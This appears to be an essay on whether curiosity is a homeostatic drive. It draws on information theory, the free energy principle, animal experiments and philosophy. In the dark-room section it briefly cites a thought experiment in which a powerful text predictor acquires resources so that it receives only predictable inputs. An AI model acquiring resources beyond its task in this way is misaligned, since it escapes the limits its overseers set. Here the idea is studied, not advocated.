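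With an unlimited hypothesis space, there may be no target to reach. Imagine a lever D whose chance of showing a 1 could be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. Each pull narrows the range, but no number of pulls determines the exact chance. The expected total information gain grows without limit, roughly as half of log₂ n, where n is the number of pulls, so each further bit takes about three times as many pulls as the agent has already made.

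The agent's entropy about D is infinite both before and after the first pull, so the difference between them is undefined. The KL divergence is still well defined, and the expected gain from the first pull is about 0.28 bits. Differential entropy is a substitute that can be subtracted, but it can fall without limit as the agent learns, so it has no lowest value to serve as a setpoint. Information gain is therefore more general than drive reduction, which matches it only when the initial entropy is finite.

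Every brain and computer has a finite memory and can store a probability only to so many decimal places, which does restore a minimum. But the agent's satisfaction would then depend on how precisely it can store a number, and giving it more memory would make it curious about D again.

### Information gaps and levels of arousal

Psychologists came to see curiosity as a deficit without any of this mathematics. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) trace the idea to William James, who wrote in 1890 of a gap in knowledge, and to Daniel Berlyne, who suggested in 1960 that animals find uncertainty uncomfortable. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, developed it into the information-gap theory, which holds that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Getting the missing information removes the feeling, as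 eating removes hunger. Loewenstein wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, why it goes with impulsive behaviour, and why satisfying it so often disappoints.

His gap is narrower than entropy, which counts every open question. Few people know how many windows the building across the street has, and few feel deprived by this until someone asks. *The demand for and avoidance of information* describes the gaps that matter as specific unanswered questions that capture attention. It also describes people avoiding information about questions they dislike thinking about. Two patients may be equally unsure about a test result, yet one opens the envelope at once while the other leaves it in a drawer. A drive equal to entropy would not explain the difference, because their entropy is the same.

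Treating curiosity as deprivation makes it hard to explain why people seek it out voluntarily, an objection Loewenstein raised against earlier theories. Many people buy detective novels, though few would skip lunch every day for the pleasure of being hungry at dinner. A homeostatic agent that raises its drive by three units and then lowers it by three gets no net reward, and with discounting the total is negative. The entropy version handles this better, because the reader didn't know who the murderer was before opening the book either, so opening it need not have added any uncertainty. But it is then hard to explain why the same ignorance caused no discomfort while the book was in the shop.

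Noordewier (2020) divides curiosity into a deprivation motive, to reduce the uncertainty of not knowing, and a discovery motive, to expand one's knowledge. How curiosity feels depends on which is stronger. The deprivation motive has the form of keeping a setpoint, but it is much less clear what state the discovery motive would restore.

In the 1950s Donald Hebb proposed a different setpoint, a middling level of arousal that people try to maintain. *On what motivates us* classes his theory among those based on homeostasis. Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *Intrinsically motivated machines*, give dark rooms and noisy rooms as examples of under- and over-stimulation, both of which cause fear. According to Barto's *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Berlyne similarly thought that moderately novel things are the most pleasant, because as novelty increases, its unpleasant effects overtake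 its rewarding ones.

It is easy to build an agent on this principle. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* gives a formula whose reward is highest when prediction error equals a value chosen by the designer. If that value is 0.09, the agent will settle on lever C, whose average error stays at 0.09 even after the agent has learned everything about it. If it is 0.25, the agent will settle on lever A. The agent stops learning in both cases. Oudeyer and Kaplan point out that the designer has to pick the value by intuition and that one value may not suit every situation.

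William Dember and Robert Earl's theory avoids this by letting the target change. In an experiment that Barto recounts, Dember, Earl and a colleague put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. Horizontal stripes look much the same to a rat as it runs, while vertical ones keep changing. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal stripes later moved to the vertical ones, but rats that began with the vertical stripes rarely switched. In a second experiment, the rats chose between horizontal stripes and plain walls. They moved towards the stripes, which were now the more complex option, so a liking for vertical lines does not explain the first result.

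Dember and Earl concluded that an animal prefers things slightly more complex than it is used to. Once it gets used to them, they seem simpler, and it wants something more complex again. The preferred complexity could be called a setpoint, but an odd one, since the animal moves it by reaching it. A fever also moves the target for body temperature, but the body can reach the new temperature and stay there.

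### Homeostatic and heterostatic motivation

Some of Hull's successors accounted for exploration by adding drives to explore, manipulate and be active. The psychologist Robert White objected in 1959 that this would change the concept of a drive beyond recognition. Barto reports three of his reasons. Exploring does not make up for a shortage in the body's tissues. It tends to tail off gradually, with no equivalent of the meal that ends a hunt. And an increase in the supposed drive can be rewarding, as when an animal looks for novelty. White thought homeostatic theories were incomplete rather than wrong. In his view, the urge to deal effectively with one's surroundings filled the time between homeostatic emergencies.

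The first two reasons don't count for much against entropy as a drive. The definition doesn't mention tissues, and the gains from lever C also tail off gradually. The third is more serious. Suppose the agent looks behind a curtain and finds a fourth lever, showing an unknown digit, that none of its hypotheses allowed for. Its entropy goes up by 1 bit, which counts as a punishment for a homeostatic agent. Pulling the lever only recovers that bit, and with γ = 0.9 the whole episode earns −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. An agent that could foresee this would leave the curtain alone. If its hypotheses had already covered everything that might be behind the curtain, looking would have been worthwhile. White's objection therefore holds against entropy reduction only when exploring raises new questions instead of just answering old ones.

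Kaplan and Oudeyer state White's conclusion more strongly, writing that the general tendency to explore is never satiated, but their own experiment suggests a qualification. They put a four-legged robot on a play mat with some toys and rewarded it for learning progress. Over about half a day it concentrated on biting, then on looking around, then on making sounds, and eventually on biting the toy that could be bitten and talking to another robot that answered. It moved on from each activity as it stopped improving. Every particular interest was satiable, but the robot's tendency to have interests persisted. Half a day is too short to tell whether that tendency would have lasted once there was nothing left to learn on the mat.

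Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, distinguish homeostatic from heterostatic motivations, and later engineers adopted the distinction. As Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018) summarise it in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, a homeostatic motivation can be satiated and leads an agent to settle into familiar, predictable states. A heterostatic motivation, such as curiosity, pushes the agent out of its habitual states. *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* shows the contrast with simple formulas. A robot that seeks novelty earns a reward proportional to its prediction error, while a robot that seeks familiarity earns a reward inversely proportional to that error.

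Reducing uncertainty can pass or fail this test, depending on what the uncertainty is about. The same paper defines information gain as a reduction in the entropy of the *events* a robot encounters. Suppose the robot estimates probabilities from simple frequencies and has seen four events once each, giving an entropy of 2 bits. If it sees the first event four more times, the entropy drops to 1.55 bits, so the robot is rewarded for seeing the same event repeatedly. An agent rewarded for reducing the entropy of its *hypotheses* gets no reward for repeating an observation that can't distinguish between them.

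*Learning autonomy in two or three steps* quotes another way to distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic motivations, from Gianluca Baldassarre. In his account, extrinsic motivations depend on the levels and variations of bodily needs, while intrinsic ones depend on the levels and variations of skills and knowledge, which the brain detects directly. The two kinds of motivation then differ in what they depend on, but can have the same form.

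Two models from Araya, a company in Tokyo, combine the two tendencies. In the first, Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation*, gave an agent the reward

r = error of predictor 1 − α × error of predictor 2

Both predictors predict where the agent will be next from its present position and action, but predictor 2 is also given what the agent will do once it gets there. The first term pushes the agent towards places it can't yet predict, and the second towards places where its own habits make prediction easier. The number α sets the strength of the second, "homeostatic" term.

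Magrans de Abril and Kanai tested the agent in a simulated area with three rooms, running it 150,000 times for ten steps each, with three repetitions for every value of α from 0 to 7. As α rose, the agent spent more time near the doors, where movement was hardest to predict, and its final model became more accurate. At α = 7 the model's error was 0.87, but an agent that moved at random did better, with 0.67. They consider this comparison unfair, because every run began at a random spot and so even the random agent saw the whole area. When all runs began in the bottom room, the random agent reached the top room only 145 times on average in 150,000 runs, far less often than any of the curious agents did. The familiarity term does seem to help, but it has no setpoint, because the agent gets more reward the more familiar a place is, with no target level of familiarity.

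The model by Yu and colleagues is closer to a real drive. One network predicts the next state from the present state and the agent's action. A second predicts it without the action, so it can only learn what the agent usually does. The gap between their predictions, measured as a KL divergence, is the drive. Training the second network closes the gap, which Yu and colleagues call boredom, and the reward is the drive before training minus the drive after. The setpoint is zero. Once the gap has closed, there is no more reward, so the agent learns to choose actions that open a new one. Yu and colleagues describe the effect as widening the region in which the agent is comfortable.

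They let the agent move for 30,000 steps through a simulated landscape of hills and valleys, then trained its predictor for another 30,000 on what it had collected, and compared it with other agents over 128 runs each. The mean errors were:

| Training data or reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Data covering the whole landscape evenly | 0.84% |
| Boredom-driven reward | 1.24% |
| Ordinary learning progress | 1.29% |
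| Rewards drawn from the boredom agent's records | 1.30% |
| Random numbers as rewards | 1.63% |
| Random walk | 22.1% |

The advantage over ordinary learning progress is statistically significant but tiny. The agents in the fourth row received rewards that another agent had earned at the same point in its run, regardless of their own behavior, yet came within 0.06 percentage points of the best result. Most of the improvement over the random walk therefore can't have come from responding to boredom. The experiment shows that a homeostatic and a heterostatic part can work together in one agent, but it is weak evidence that the agent learns well because of the combination.

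### Free energy and the dark room

The most ambitious attempt to bring every goal under homeostasis is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from the mid-2000s onwards. It holds, in the words of *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), that organisms "act to keep themselves in their expected phenotypic and ontogenetic states", meaning the states typical of that kind of creature and its stage of development. They do so by minimising a quantity called free energy:

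F = −log₂ P(o) + KL(beliefs ‖ beliefs that o justifies)

P(o) is the probability that the organism's model assigns to its observation o, so the first term is surprise, measured in bits. The second term is the distance between what the organism believes about the causes of o and what it ought to believe. The organism can reduce the first term by acting to observe something more probable, and the second by updating its beliefs, which is perception. Friston calls this process active inference.

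Keeping an ordinary setpoint can be described as minimising surprise. Suppose an animal's model gives body temperature a normal distribution centred on 37°C. The surprise at a temperature T is then a constant plus a multiple of (T − 37)², so minimising it amounts to a drive with a setpoint of 37°C. Orseau's Shannon agent is instead rewarded with −log₂ of the probability it gave to each observation, so it maximises the surprise that Friston's organisms minimise.

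That comparison raises the best-known objection, which is that a creature that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. In *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied that surprise depends on the creature's model. Suppose an animal's model gives total darkness and silence a probability of 1 in 1,000 at any moment, and each of several ordinary scenes a probability of about 1 in 8. A moment in the dark then carries about 10 bits of surprise and an ordinary scene only about 3, so the animal leaves. It would also get hungry if it stayed, and because it doesn't expect to starve, hunger would add to its surprise.

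Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, object that if people leave dark rooms because they expect not to be in them, the same kind of expectation can explain anything anybody does, and "expectation" becomes another word for desire. It also matters whether the expectation is learned. If it is, an animal that stays in the dark long enough should come to expect darkness and be content there. An expectation that the animal can't unlearn is a setpoint.

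Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, accepts something like this distinction. He writes that prediction errors wear away beliefs but drive desires. An animal whose temperature is 35°C shivers rather than coming to expect 35°C. Kiefer also describes an artificial version of the dark room, in which a powerful text predictor that can take its own earlier outputs into account might learn to acquire resources to ensure that it received only easily predictable inputs. This is a thought experiment, and he reports no system that has done it, but the objective he describes, prediction accuracy, includes no preference for interesting text.

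Sun and Firestone's article drew two replies in the same year. Sander Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argued that living things have optimistic expectations about how they will fare and act to make them come true. That may well be so, but it is still an appeal to expectations that the creature brings with it. Anil Seth and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, relied instead on planning. A creature that looks ahead can't minimise the surprise of observations it hasn't made yet, so it chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*:

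G = expected surprise − expected information gain

Surprise here is measured against the observations the creature prefers. The information gain, which Friston calls epistemic value, is about the hidden causes of observations. G subtracts this gain, so minimising G means seeking information about those causes.

Suppose the agent at the levers prefers 1s, and its preferences give them a probability of 0.8. A 1 then carries a surprise of 0.32 bits and a 0 carries 2.32. At first each lever seems equally likely to show a 0 or a 1, so the expected surprise is 1.32 for each. Subtracting the information gain gives G = 1.32 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.79 for C, so the agent pulls B, which has the lowest G. If B turns out to show only 0s, its G rises to 2.32 and the agent switches to C. If C turns out to favour 1s, its G eventually settles near 0.52, and the agent keeps pulling C for the 1s it prefers.

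If the agent has no preference between 0s and 1s, the expected surprise is 1 bit for every lever at every stage and doesn't affect its choices. The agent then behaves exactly like the KL agent. It won't stay in a dark room once it has nothing to learn there, provided it can learn something elsewhere. These choices depend only on the information gain in G, not on the part that deals with keeping to expected states.

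### Does the reward for learning follow from the principle?

Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, who had all signed the reply with Seth, examined where the second term comes from in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021). Free energy can also be written as the inaccuracy of the agent's explanation of an observation plus the distance its beliefs had to move to reach that explanation. The natural way to extend this into the future is to take its average over what the agent might observe. But the distance that beliefs are expected to move is the expected information gain, and in this formula it has a plus sign. An agent that minimised free energy in the future, in this straightforward sense, would avoid changing its mind. To get G, one has to subtract the expected information gain from that quantity:

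G = free energy of the future − expected information gain

Millidge and colleagues concluded that exploration does not follow directly from minimising free energy over time. They proposed a different objective, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires, from which a reward for information can be derived. This could partly support the homeostatic view, since closing that gap still sounds like seeking a target. But the new objective differs from free energy minimisation, the principle that was supposed to cover all living things.

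In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), Bert de Vries and colleagues showed that an agent can plan with G while minimising only an ordinary free energy. The designer has to add preferences and "epistemic priors" to the agent's model of the world. The epistemic priors make informative plans more probable in advance. The mathematics is tidier than before, and curiosity now counts as keeping to what the agent expects, because the designer has made the agent expect to be curious.

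The free energy principle is broad enough to accommodate such additions easily. *The Problem of Meaning*, which defends the principle, accepts that even a swinging pendulum or the governor of a steam engine can be described as minimising free energy. It therefore distinguishes "mere" active inference, which only describes how two connected systems come to match each other, from "adaptive" active inference, in which a system chooses actions by their expected free energy. Its example of adaptive active inference is a simulated bacterium that learns to swim towards food.

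The paper discusses critics who object that a system which keeps returning to the same set of states can't capture development, in which a living thing takes on kinds of order it has never had before, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. The paper replies that a system can revisit its typical states on average without ever settling in any of them, and that its history could still shape it. As far as its authors know, nobody has yet built the formal models that would show this.

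## Do animals seek knowledge apart from their bodily needs?

Animals seem to explore for reasons other than relieving hunger, thirst or some other bodily need. If they didn't, a hungry animal with food in front of it would eat rather than explore, and no animal would give up food or accept pain to learn something it couldn't use. Experimenters have tested predictions like these since the 1920s, and the predictions have mostly failed, although nearly every experiment leaves some other explanation open.

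### Rats, octopuses and other explorers

In 1925 the psychologist J. F. Dashiell kept rats without food for 24 hours and then returned them to their home cages, where food was available. Rats that found fresh bedding there ignored the food at first. Nagel quotes Dashiell's observation that they "give themselves up for a while to explorations". Hunger alone can't explain this, since exploring delayed the meal. But the delay may have been short, and the rats might have explored out of fear. An unfamiliar smell in the nest could mean an intruder, and an animal is easy to catch while it is eating.

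C. J. Warden reported in 1931 that rats would cross a floor that gave them painful electric shocks to explore a new area, even when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. Fear is a poor explanation, because the rats could have avoided the shocks by staying where they were. Hunger might still have played an indirect part, because a rat that has often found food while exploring could come to like exploring, much as a dog learns to salivate at a sound that regularly precedes meat.

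Daniel Berlyne argued in 1966 that animals explore too early in life to have learned to associate exploring with satisfying bodily needs. Willard Small had already observed in 1899 that a rat's curiosity outweighs its fear by three weeks of age. A 1934 experiment by Dennis gives more direct evidence, because his rats had never eaten outside their cages. They still explored mazes systematically, and a rat that had last taken the left branch usually took the right one next. In later mazes, where both branches soon led to the same spot, rats no longer showed a strong preference for the branch they hadn't just taken. The rats had therefore been switching branches to reach a different place, not for the sake of making a different turn.

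Nagel points out that this is a good habit for a forager, since the longer an animal has been away from a place, the more likely food is to have appeared there. Evolution may well have favoured rats that explored because they ate better, but Dennis's rats had no reason of their own to expect a meal in the maze.

It can be hard to tell whether an animal that investigates an unfamiliar object has mistaken it for food. In 1966 Glickman and Sroges gave wooden blocks, steel chains, rubber tubing and crumpled paper to more than 200 zoo animals. An Orinoco crocodile bit everything. One porcupine ignored the objects in its first session, then chewed them all in the second while dancing on its hind legs. Without a comparison, nobody could tell which animals were curious and which were hungry, frightened or confused.

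In 2006, Kuba and colleagues compared how hungry and well-fed octopuses responded to shellfish and plastic toys of similar size dropped into their tanks. Hungry octopuses were more likely to explore the shellfish by touch, but hunger made no difference to how often they explored the toys. If the octopuses had mistaken the toys for food, hunger should have increased their interest in both. In a related study, most of the octopuses passed the toys from arm to arm or towed them across the water. The hunger comparison separates exploring from feeding more clearly than Dashiell's result does, but it doesn't show why the octopuses explored the toys. They may simply have liked having something to handle.

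Exploring can be useful long afterwards, as Renner showed in a 1988 experiment. He compared rats from plain cages with rats from cages that contained wooden toys, tunnels and metal enclosures. A noisy remote-controlled car chased each rat around an arena with a hidden escape route. All the rats explored the arena, but only those from the furnished cages escaped within the three-minute limit. Their earlier exploring may have taught them how to deal with objects or may just have made them bolder. Either way, they had explored before there was anything to escape from, so they can't have been doing it for the eventual benefit.

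### Paying for answers

In 1950 Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers, which they had to work in the right order to open a metal flap. The monkeys could see from the start that there was nothing to eat inside. They kept at it until they could open it with high accuracy, and Harlow wrote that their learning curve looked like that of animals working for food or water. Kidd and Hayden (2015) report in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* that he attributed this to a basic drive, a "manipulatory motive". Naming the motive doesn't settle whether the monkeys wanted to know how the device worked or only to get the flap open.

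Giving up a reward for information that brings no other benefit is better evidence of a wish to know. In an experiment Wang and Hayden published in 2019, monkeys gave up some of their juice to see chance outcomes that they could do nothing about. According to Nagel, the amount they would give up was proportional to the information they gained, and it was highest for gambles close to 50–50. Seeing the result of an even gamble provides 1 bit, while a 90–10 gamble provides 0.469 bits on average, so a monkey that follows this rule will give up about twice as much juice for the first.

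The monkeys may not have known that the information was useless. Kidd and Hayden had warned in 2015 that an animal might wrongly assume that what it sees will help it later, or might follow a learned or evolved policy of gathering information because information is usually useful. An observer would find it very hard to tell either case apart from curiosity.

Researchers can tell people, unlike other animals, what is and isn't at stake. In 2016 Hsee and Ruan left participants in a room for four minutes, supposedly to wait for another study, with a box of pens they could click to pass the time. Ten pens had red stickers, which meant that clicking them would give a painful shock. Ten had green stickers and were safe. The other ten had yellow stickers, and the research assistant said that some of these would shock and some would not. Participants clicked the yellow pens most, with an average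 of 4.16, against 1.69 for the green pens and 1.03 for the red ones.

Someone who wanted the stimulation of a shock could have clicked the red pens, and someone who only wanted to fidget could have clicked the green ones. Nagel adds that anyone bored enough to want variety could have alternated between the two. The uncertainty itself therefore seems to have attracted people to the yellow pens, though some more than others (the standard deviation was 3.67). The experiment can't separate wanting to find out from enjoying a gamble. A pen that shocked at random on each click, like lever A with its fair coin, would help, because a gambler would keep clicking it, while someone who wanted to learn about the pen would eventually stop.

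In 2020, Lau and colleagues compared curiosity directly with hunger. They showed participants a trivia question, a video of a magic trick or, when the participants were hungry, a picture of a snack. Participants could then gamble, risking an electric shock for a chance at the answer or the snack. They took greater risks when they were more curious or had a stronger craving. Offers of answers and offers of snacks activated the same brain areas, including reward areas in the striatum.

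Shared brain activity doesn't show that curiosity is a kind of hunger, however. A person deciding whether to risk a shock for an answer has to compare two very different things, just like a person deciding whether to risk one for a snack. The philosopher Peter Carruthers notes in *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* that many researchers think good and bad feelings provide a common scale for such decisions. If they are right, some of the same brain areas should be active whenever people weigh up something they want, whether or not it has a setpoint.

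### The peak at middling confidence

Curiosity also varies with how much people already know. In 2009 Kang and colleagues asked people trivia questions and had them rate how curious they were and how confident they were of the answer. Curiosity was highest at moderate confidence and lower when people had no idea or were nearly certain. Kidd and Hayden report that participants would pay for answers they could have had for free after the session. In a 2012 experiment by Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, infants showed a similar pattern, tending to look away from sequences of events that were too predictable or too unpredictable.

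This pattern fits poorly with the view that ignorance is a drive and entropy measures it. Suppose a trivia question has ten plausible answers. Someone with no idea which is right has an entropy of 3.32 bits, and someone hesitating between two has 1 bit. The second person has less uncertainty to remove but is probably more curious. Wang and Hayden's gambles could not reveal this because they had only two outcomes, and uncertainty between two outcomes is greatest at the middling probability of 50%.

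One explanation is that partial knowledge makes learning easier, so curiosity directs effort to where progress is likely. Loewenstein proposes that a little information, like a first taste of food, makes people want more. People may also have middling confidence because they were already interested in a subject and had learned a little about it. Ratings of questions that people have not studied for the experiment can't show whether the interest or the knowledge came first.

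### Is the goal an answer, or knowing it?

Exploring, handling things and gambling all tend to bring new knowledge, so the experiments are better evidence that curiosity is separate from bodily needs than evidence of what it aims at. Psychologists and philosophers have usually defined curiosity as a desire to know. Such a desire seems to require some idea of knowing, and researchers dispute whether even monkeys can represent their own states of mind. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig used this point to argue that curiosity in animals and small children can't be a desire for knowledge.

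Whitcomb (2010), in *Curiosity was framed*, considers whether a rat could want knowledge without having the concept of knowledge. When Aristotle was thirsty he wanted H₂O, although he had never heard of it, because he wanted water and water is H₂O. A rat might likewise want knowledge while thinking of it in some other way. Whitcomb doubts this, because a rat or a small child may have no concept of any kind for the state that would satisfy its curiosity. He proposes instead that the content of curiosity is a question. To be curious about where the food is, an animal need only be able to think about food and places.

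Ordinary speech gives the view some support. People express beliefs by making assertions, but they express curiosity by asking questions. Friedman (2013), in *Question-Directed Attitudes*, notes that we describe inquiry with question words, as when we say that people wonder *who* did something or are curious *whether* it happened. Suppose one person is curious whether Alice ate the last slice of pizza and another is curious who ate it. Learning that Alice didn't eat it would satisfy the first person's curiosity completely but not the second's, because their questions differ.

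Whitcomb still thinks that curiosity is a desire and that only knowledge satisfies it. He compares it with hunger. A pill that made a starving person feel well fed would provide no nourishment, so the hunger would only seem satisfied. Likewise, a belief that merely feels like an answer only seems to satisfy curiosity. He also considers someone who has bought a ticket in an enormous lottery and wonders whether it will lose. The odds justify believing it will, and the belief may be true, but it would be wrong to treat the question as closed until the result is known. If justified true belief were enough to satisfy curiosity, this person would have nothing left to wonder about.

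These claims are about when curiosity is properly satisfied. They don't establish what makes an animal stop looking, which might be a false belief. Smith (2025), in *Curiosity and Mental Search*, also disputes that curiosity should stop at knowledge. He argues that people are often rightly curious about things they already know, because curiosity helps them retrieve the answer from memory. For example, a person trying to recall an actor's name may already know it and still be curious what it is.

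Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, defends the older view and finds it strange to say that anybody desires a question. Ann may want to *know* what Bob is doing, or she may want to *see* what he is doing. Both desires involve the same question, but different things satisfy them, so the question can't be the whole content of either. Haziza defines curiosity as an intrinsic desire to come to know, which other desires may outweigh. By this definition, somebody who wants to know whether the pharmacy is open only because she needs her medicine isn't curious, since her desire isn't intrinsic. Because other desires may outweigh curiosity, the definition also accommodates Friedman's example of a box whose contents will kill anyone who learns what they are. People may be curious about the box but decide, all things considered, that they don't want to know. Haziza's argument works well for Ann, who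 can tell seeing from knowing, but is less persuasive for a rat, which may never have to distinguish the two.

### Curiosity without a question

Carruthers has changed his mind about this twice. In 2018 he sided with Friedman and Whitcomb and held that animals have a motivating attitude whose content is a question, such as where the hive is. He then had to explain what triggers this attitude. He didn't want his account to require animals to think about their own minds, so he couldn't say that an animal must first judge itself ignorant.

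Carruthers first answered that ignorance can cause curiosity without the animal representing that ignorance. Suppose a chimpanzee hears two males threaten each other. One group of neurons in her brain represents a win for the first male, and another represents a win for the second. Each group inhibits the other, and if neither becomes active enough to settle the matter, she looks up and watches. But on this account curiosity could begin only after the two groups had failed to settle the matter, and it often begins almost at once. *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (Carruthers, 2024) therefore proposes a separate signal for *not known*, which competes with the others from the start. When a cat sees a new mechanical toy, the neurons for "mouse" and "ball" become partly active, but the signal for *not known* becomes stronger, and the cat approaches carefully and pats the toy. Carruthers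 calls this "model-free" metacognition because the signal carries information about the cat's ignorance without the cat representing its own mind.

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* keeps this signal but drops the question. In this theory, the signal for *not known* immediately triggers urges to attend, approach and sniff. The brain predicts what these movements will be like and gives them a good or bad feeling based on innate preferences and past rewards. The animal can then weigh the attraction of moving closer against, say, the danger. If it investigates and learns something, the signal weakens, which is rewarding and makes the animal more likely to investigate in the same way again.

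One of Carruthers's arguments for explaining curiosity without a question is that curiosity fades gradually. A young rat in a new maze slowly loses interest as it learns the layout, and an urge to explore can weaken in this way. If the rat's curiosity were directed at the question "What is around here?", that question would seem to be answered as soon as the rat found anything at all. To fit the behaviour, the question would have to be something like "What are the main landmarks, in enough detail for finding my way later?", which is a lot to attribute to a rat.

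He also argues that a question is the wrong sort of thing to play a part in decisions. Someone who meets a bear may be both afraid of it and curious what it will do. The bear's approach seems bad, but the question "What will the bear do?" is neither good nor bad in itself. If the person instead considers how rewarding it would be to learn the answer, the theory again depends on a thought about learning, yet staying to watch can seem attractive without any such thought.

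Human questions are harder to explain this way, and Carruthers treats them as learned behaviour. A parent reading a story says, "What will little-bear do?" and turns the page. The child is already curious, finds the next page satisfying and learns that such words tend to come before an answer. This could explain how a child starts asking questions, but urges and rewards may not be enough to explain why a physicist pursues one question about the origin of the universe for years, or how the physicist recognises which results would answer it.

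### Nagel on surprise

In *Knowledge and surprise*, Nagel (2023) treats surprise as both the curious animal's reward and its proxy for gaining knowledge. A standard theory of conditioning holds that animals learn only when events violate their expectations, and Nagel cites evidence that people find events more surprising the more they conflict with what they believed. An animal that finds surprise rewarding looks for events it can't predict. Each event corrects the animal's expectations, so a repetition is less surprising and the animal looks for something new. Nagel describes surprise-seeking and learning as adversaries, because the animal looks for errors in its picture of the world through the first and removes them through the second.

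An animal that plans will also pass up small surprises for the sake of larger ones later. Nagel uses this to explain why people click yellow pens that might shock them but don't keep tossing coins. People learn nothing about the next toss from a coin toss, but by clicking a pen they learn whether that particular pen gives shocks, and so form a new expectation that a later click could upset.

However, Nagel doesn't always use "surprise" in the same way. She says that random noise on a television is unsurprising because viewers don't expect any particular pattern, but she calls coin tosses mildly surprising, even though nobody expects heads more than tails. If an outcome can surprise only those who expected something else, Wang and Hayden's monkeys should not have given up the most for even gambles. Even when the expectation is clear, someone can be surprised without learning anything, as when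 lever C shows an occasional 0 to somebody who already knows that it favours 1s. Nagel's reply to such cases is that wild animals can rarely produce random events at will, though she concedes that people sometimes get stuck flipping channels.

Nagel objects to Carruthers's earlier account, in which a prediction error almost always sets off curiosity. She points out that curious animals don't wait for something to puzzle them. Warden's rats went looking for new places, and Dashiell's rats may have started searching the bedding without anything unexpected happening there first. A person can also grow more curious about what is in a sealed envelope over three days, even though the envelope looks the same. Nagel also doubts that innate and previously rewarded actions are enough to explain why octopuses tow toys across the water.

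Carruthers had also written that ignorance makes people curious only when it seems relevant to their goals, values or interests. His example is a walker who likes wildlife and goes to look at something moving in a tree. Nagel questions this, asking whether someone who clicks a yellow pen must be "something of a pen-fancier". She thinks the attraction lies in the learning problem itself, which is new but manageable.

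Carruthers doesn't appear to have published a direct reply, and his paper on the motoric theory doesn't mention Nagel, but parts of it could be used to answer the objections. Carruthers allows that curiosity can arise spontaneously, as stray thoughts do when the mind wanders, which could explain the envelope. The urges he describes can be as general as "get closer to that thing", so an animal could act on them in ways it has never tried. He also argues that unpleasant things produce an especially strong signal of ignorance because they matter so much to survival, and that resisting an urge to investigate is itself unpleasant. This would explain why people risk a shock from the pens, but not why octopuses put so much effort into a piece of plastic.

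Nagel's point about false answers also applies to the new theory. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* states that curiosity's function is to produce knowledge and that knowledge satisfies it, but in the theory the reward comes when a signal of ignorance weakens, and a confident mistake would weaken that signal just as well as knowledge would.

### From animals to machines

Despite these disagreements, Nagel and Carruthers both hold that a creature can have the function of gaining knowledge without representing knowledge. The behavior of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, supports this view. When placed on a new patch, the worm searches nearby for about 15 minutes and then sets off in a new direction. Kidd and Hayden report that this strategy takes account of information as well as expected food, and that a network of three neurons could plausibly carry it out.

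The KL agent is much more sophisticated, but it doesn't need a concept of knowledge either. Its hypotheses in the lever example are all about levers, not about its own knowledge. A designer can add such a concept. Haber and colleagues did something close to this in 2018, when they gave an agent a second model that predicted where its model of the world would fail. This helped the agent choose longer sequences of actions from which it was likely to learn something. Predicting its own errors can therefore help a machine inquire more efficiently, but it can inquire without doing so.

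The proposed signals also differ in how they fail to track knowledge. A reward for surprise can keep a machine in front of white noise, while a signal of ignorance can switch off when the machine reaches a wrong answer. A starving person who takes Whitcomb's pill is still short of food, and their body will eventually show it. A machine with a false answer may have no equivalent of starvation, and its reward will not prompt it to look again unless the mistake leads to a new prediction error.

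## If knowledge comes as a by-product, why make it a goal?

An agent with almost any goal has reasons to find things out, as a hungry rat does when it checks which passage holds food. A designer might therefore leave knowledge out of an agent's goals and expect the agent to learn whatever its goals require.

### What free evidence is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes earlier versions of the argument by Leonard Savage in 1954, by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931, and by Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note. These arguments are meant to explain why anyone should prefer to act on probabilities based on more evidence, when a probability worked out properly from less evidence isn't a mistake.

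Suppose somebody offers the agent at the levers 10 points for correctly naming the digit lever C favours. The lever shows that digit 90% of the time, and the agent starts out thinking either digit is equally likely to be the favoured one. It expects to earn 5 points if it guesses without pulling, and 9 if it pulls once and names the digit it sees.

For the general proof, let f(j, k) be the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases where the evidence turns out to be k. In the example, f is 4.5 when the agent's answer matches the digit shown and 0.5 when it doesn't. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, but an agent that doesn't look has to pick one act for all of them. Good's theorem is the inequality

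Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

which here compares 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 with 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. The left side can never be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still do whatever it would have done otherwise. The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be.

A second pull of C, without a third, adds nothing to the expected prize. If the two digits agree, the agent gives the answer it would have given anyway. If they disagree, the odds are even again, so its first answer is as good as the other. Its overall chance of being right therefore stays at 90%, although the pull provides 0.211 bits on average. A third pull can break a tie, which raises the chance to 97.2%. The value of evidence for making a choice is thus quite different from how much the agent learns from it.

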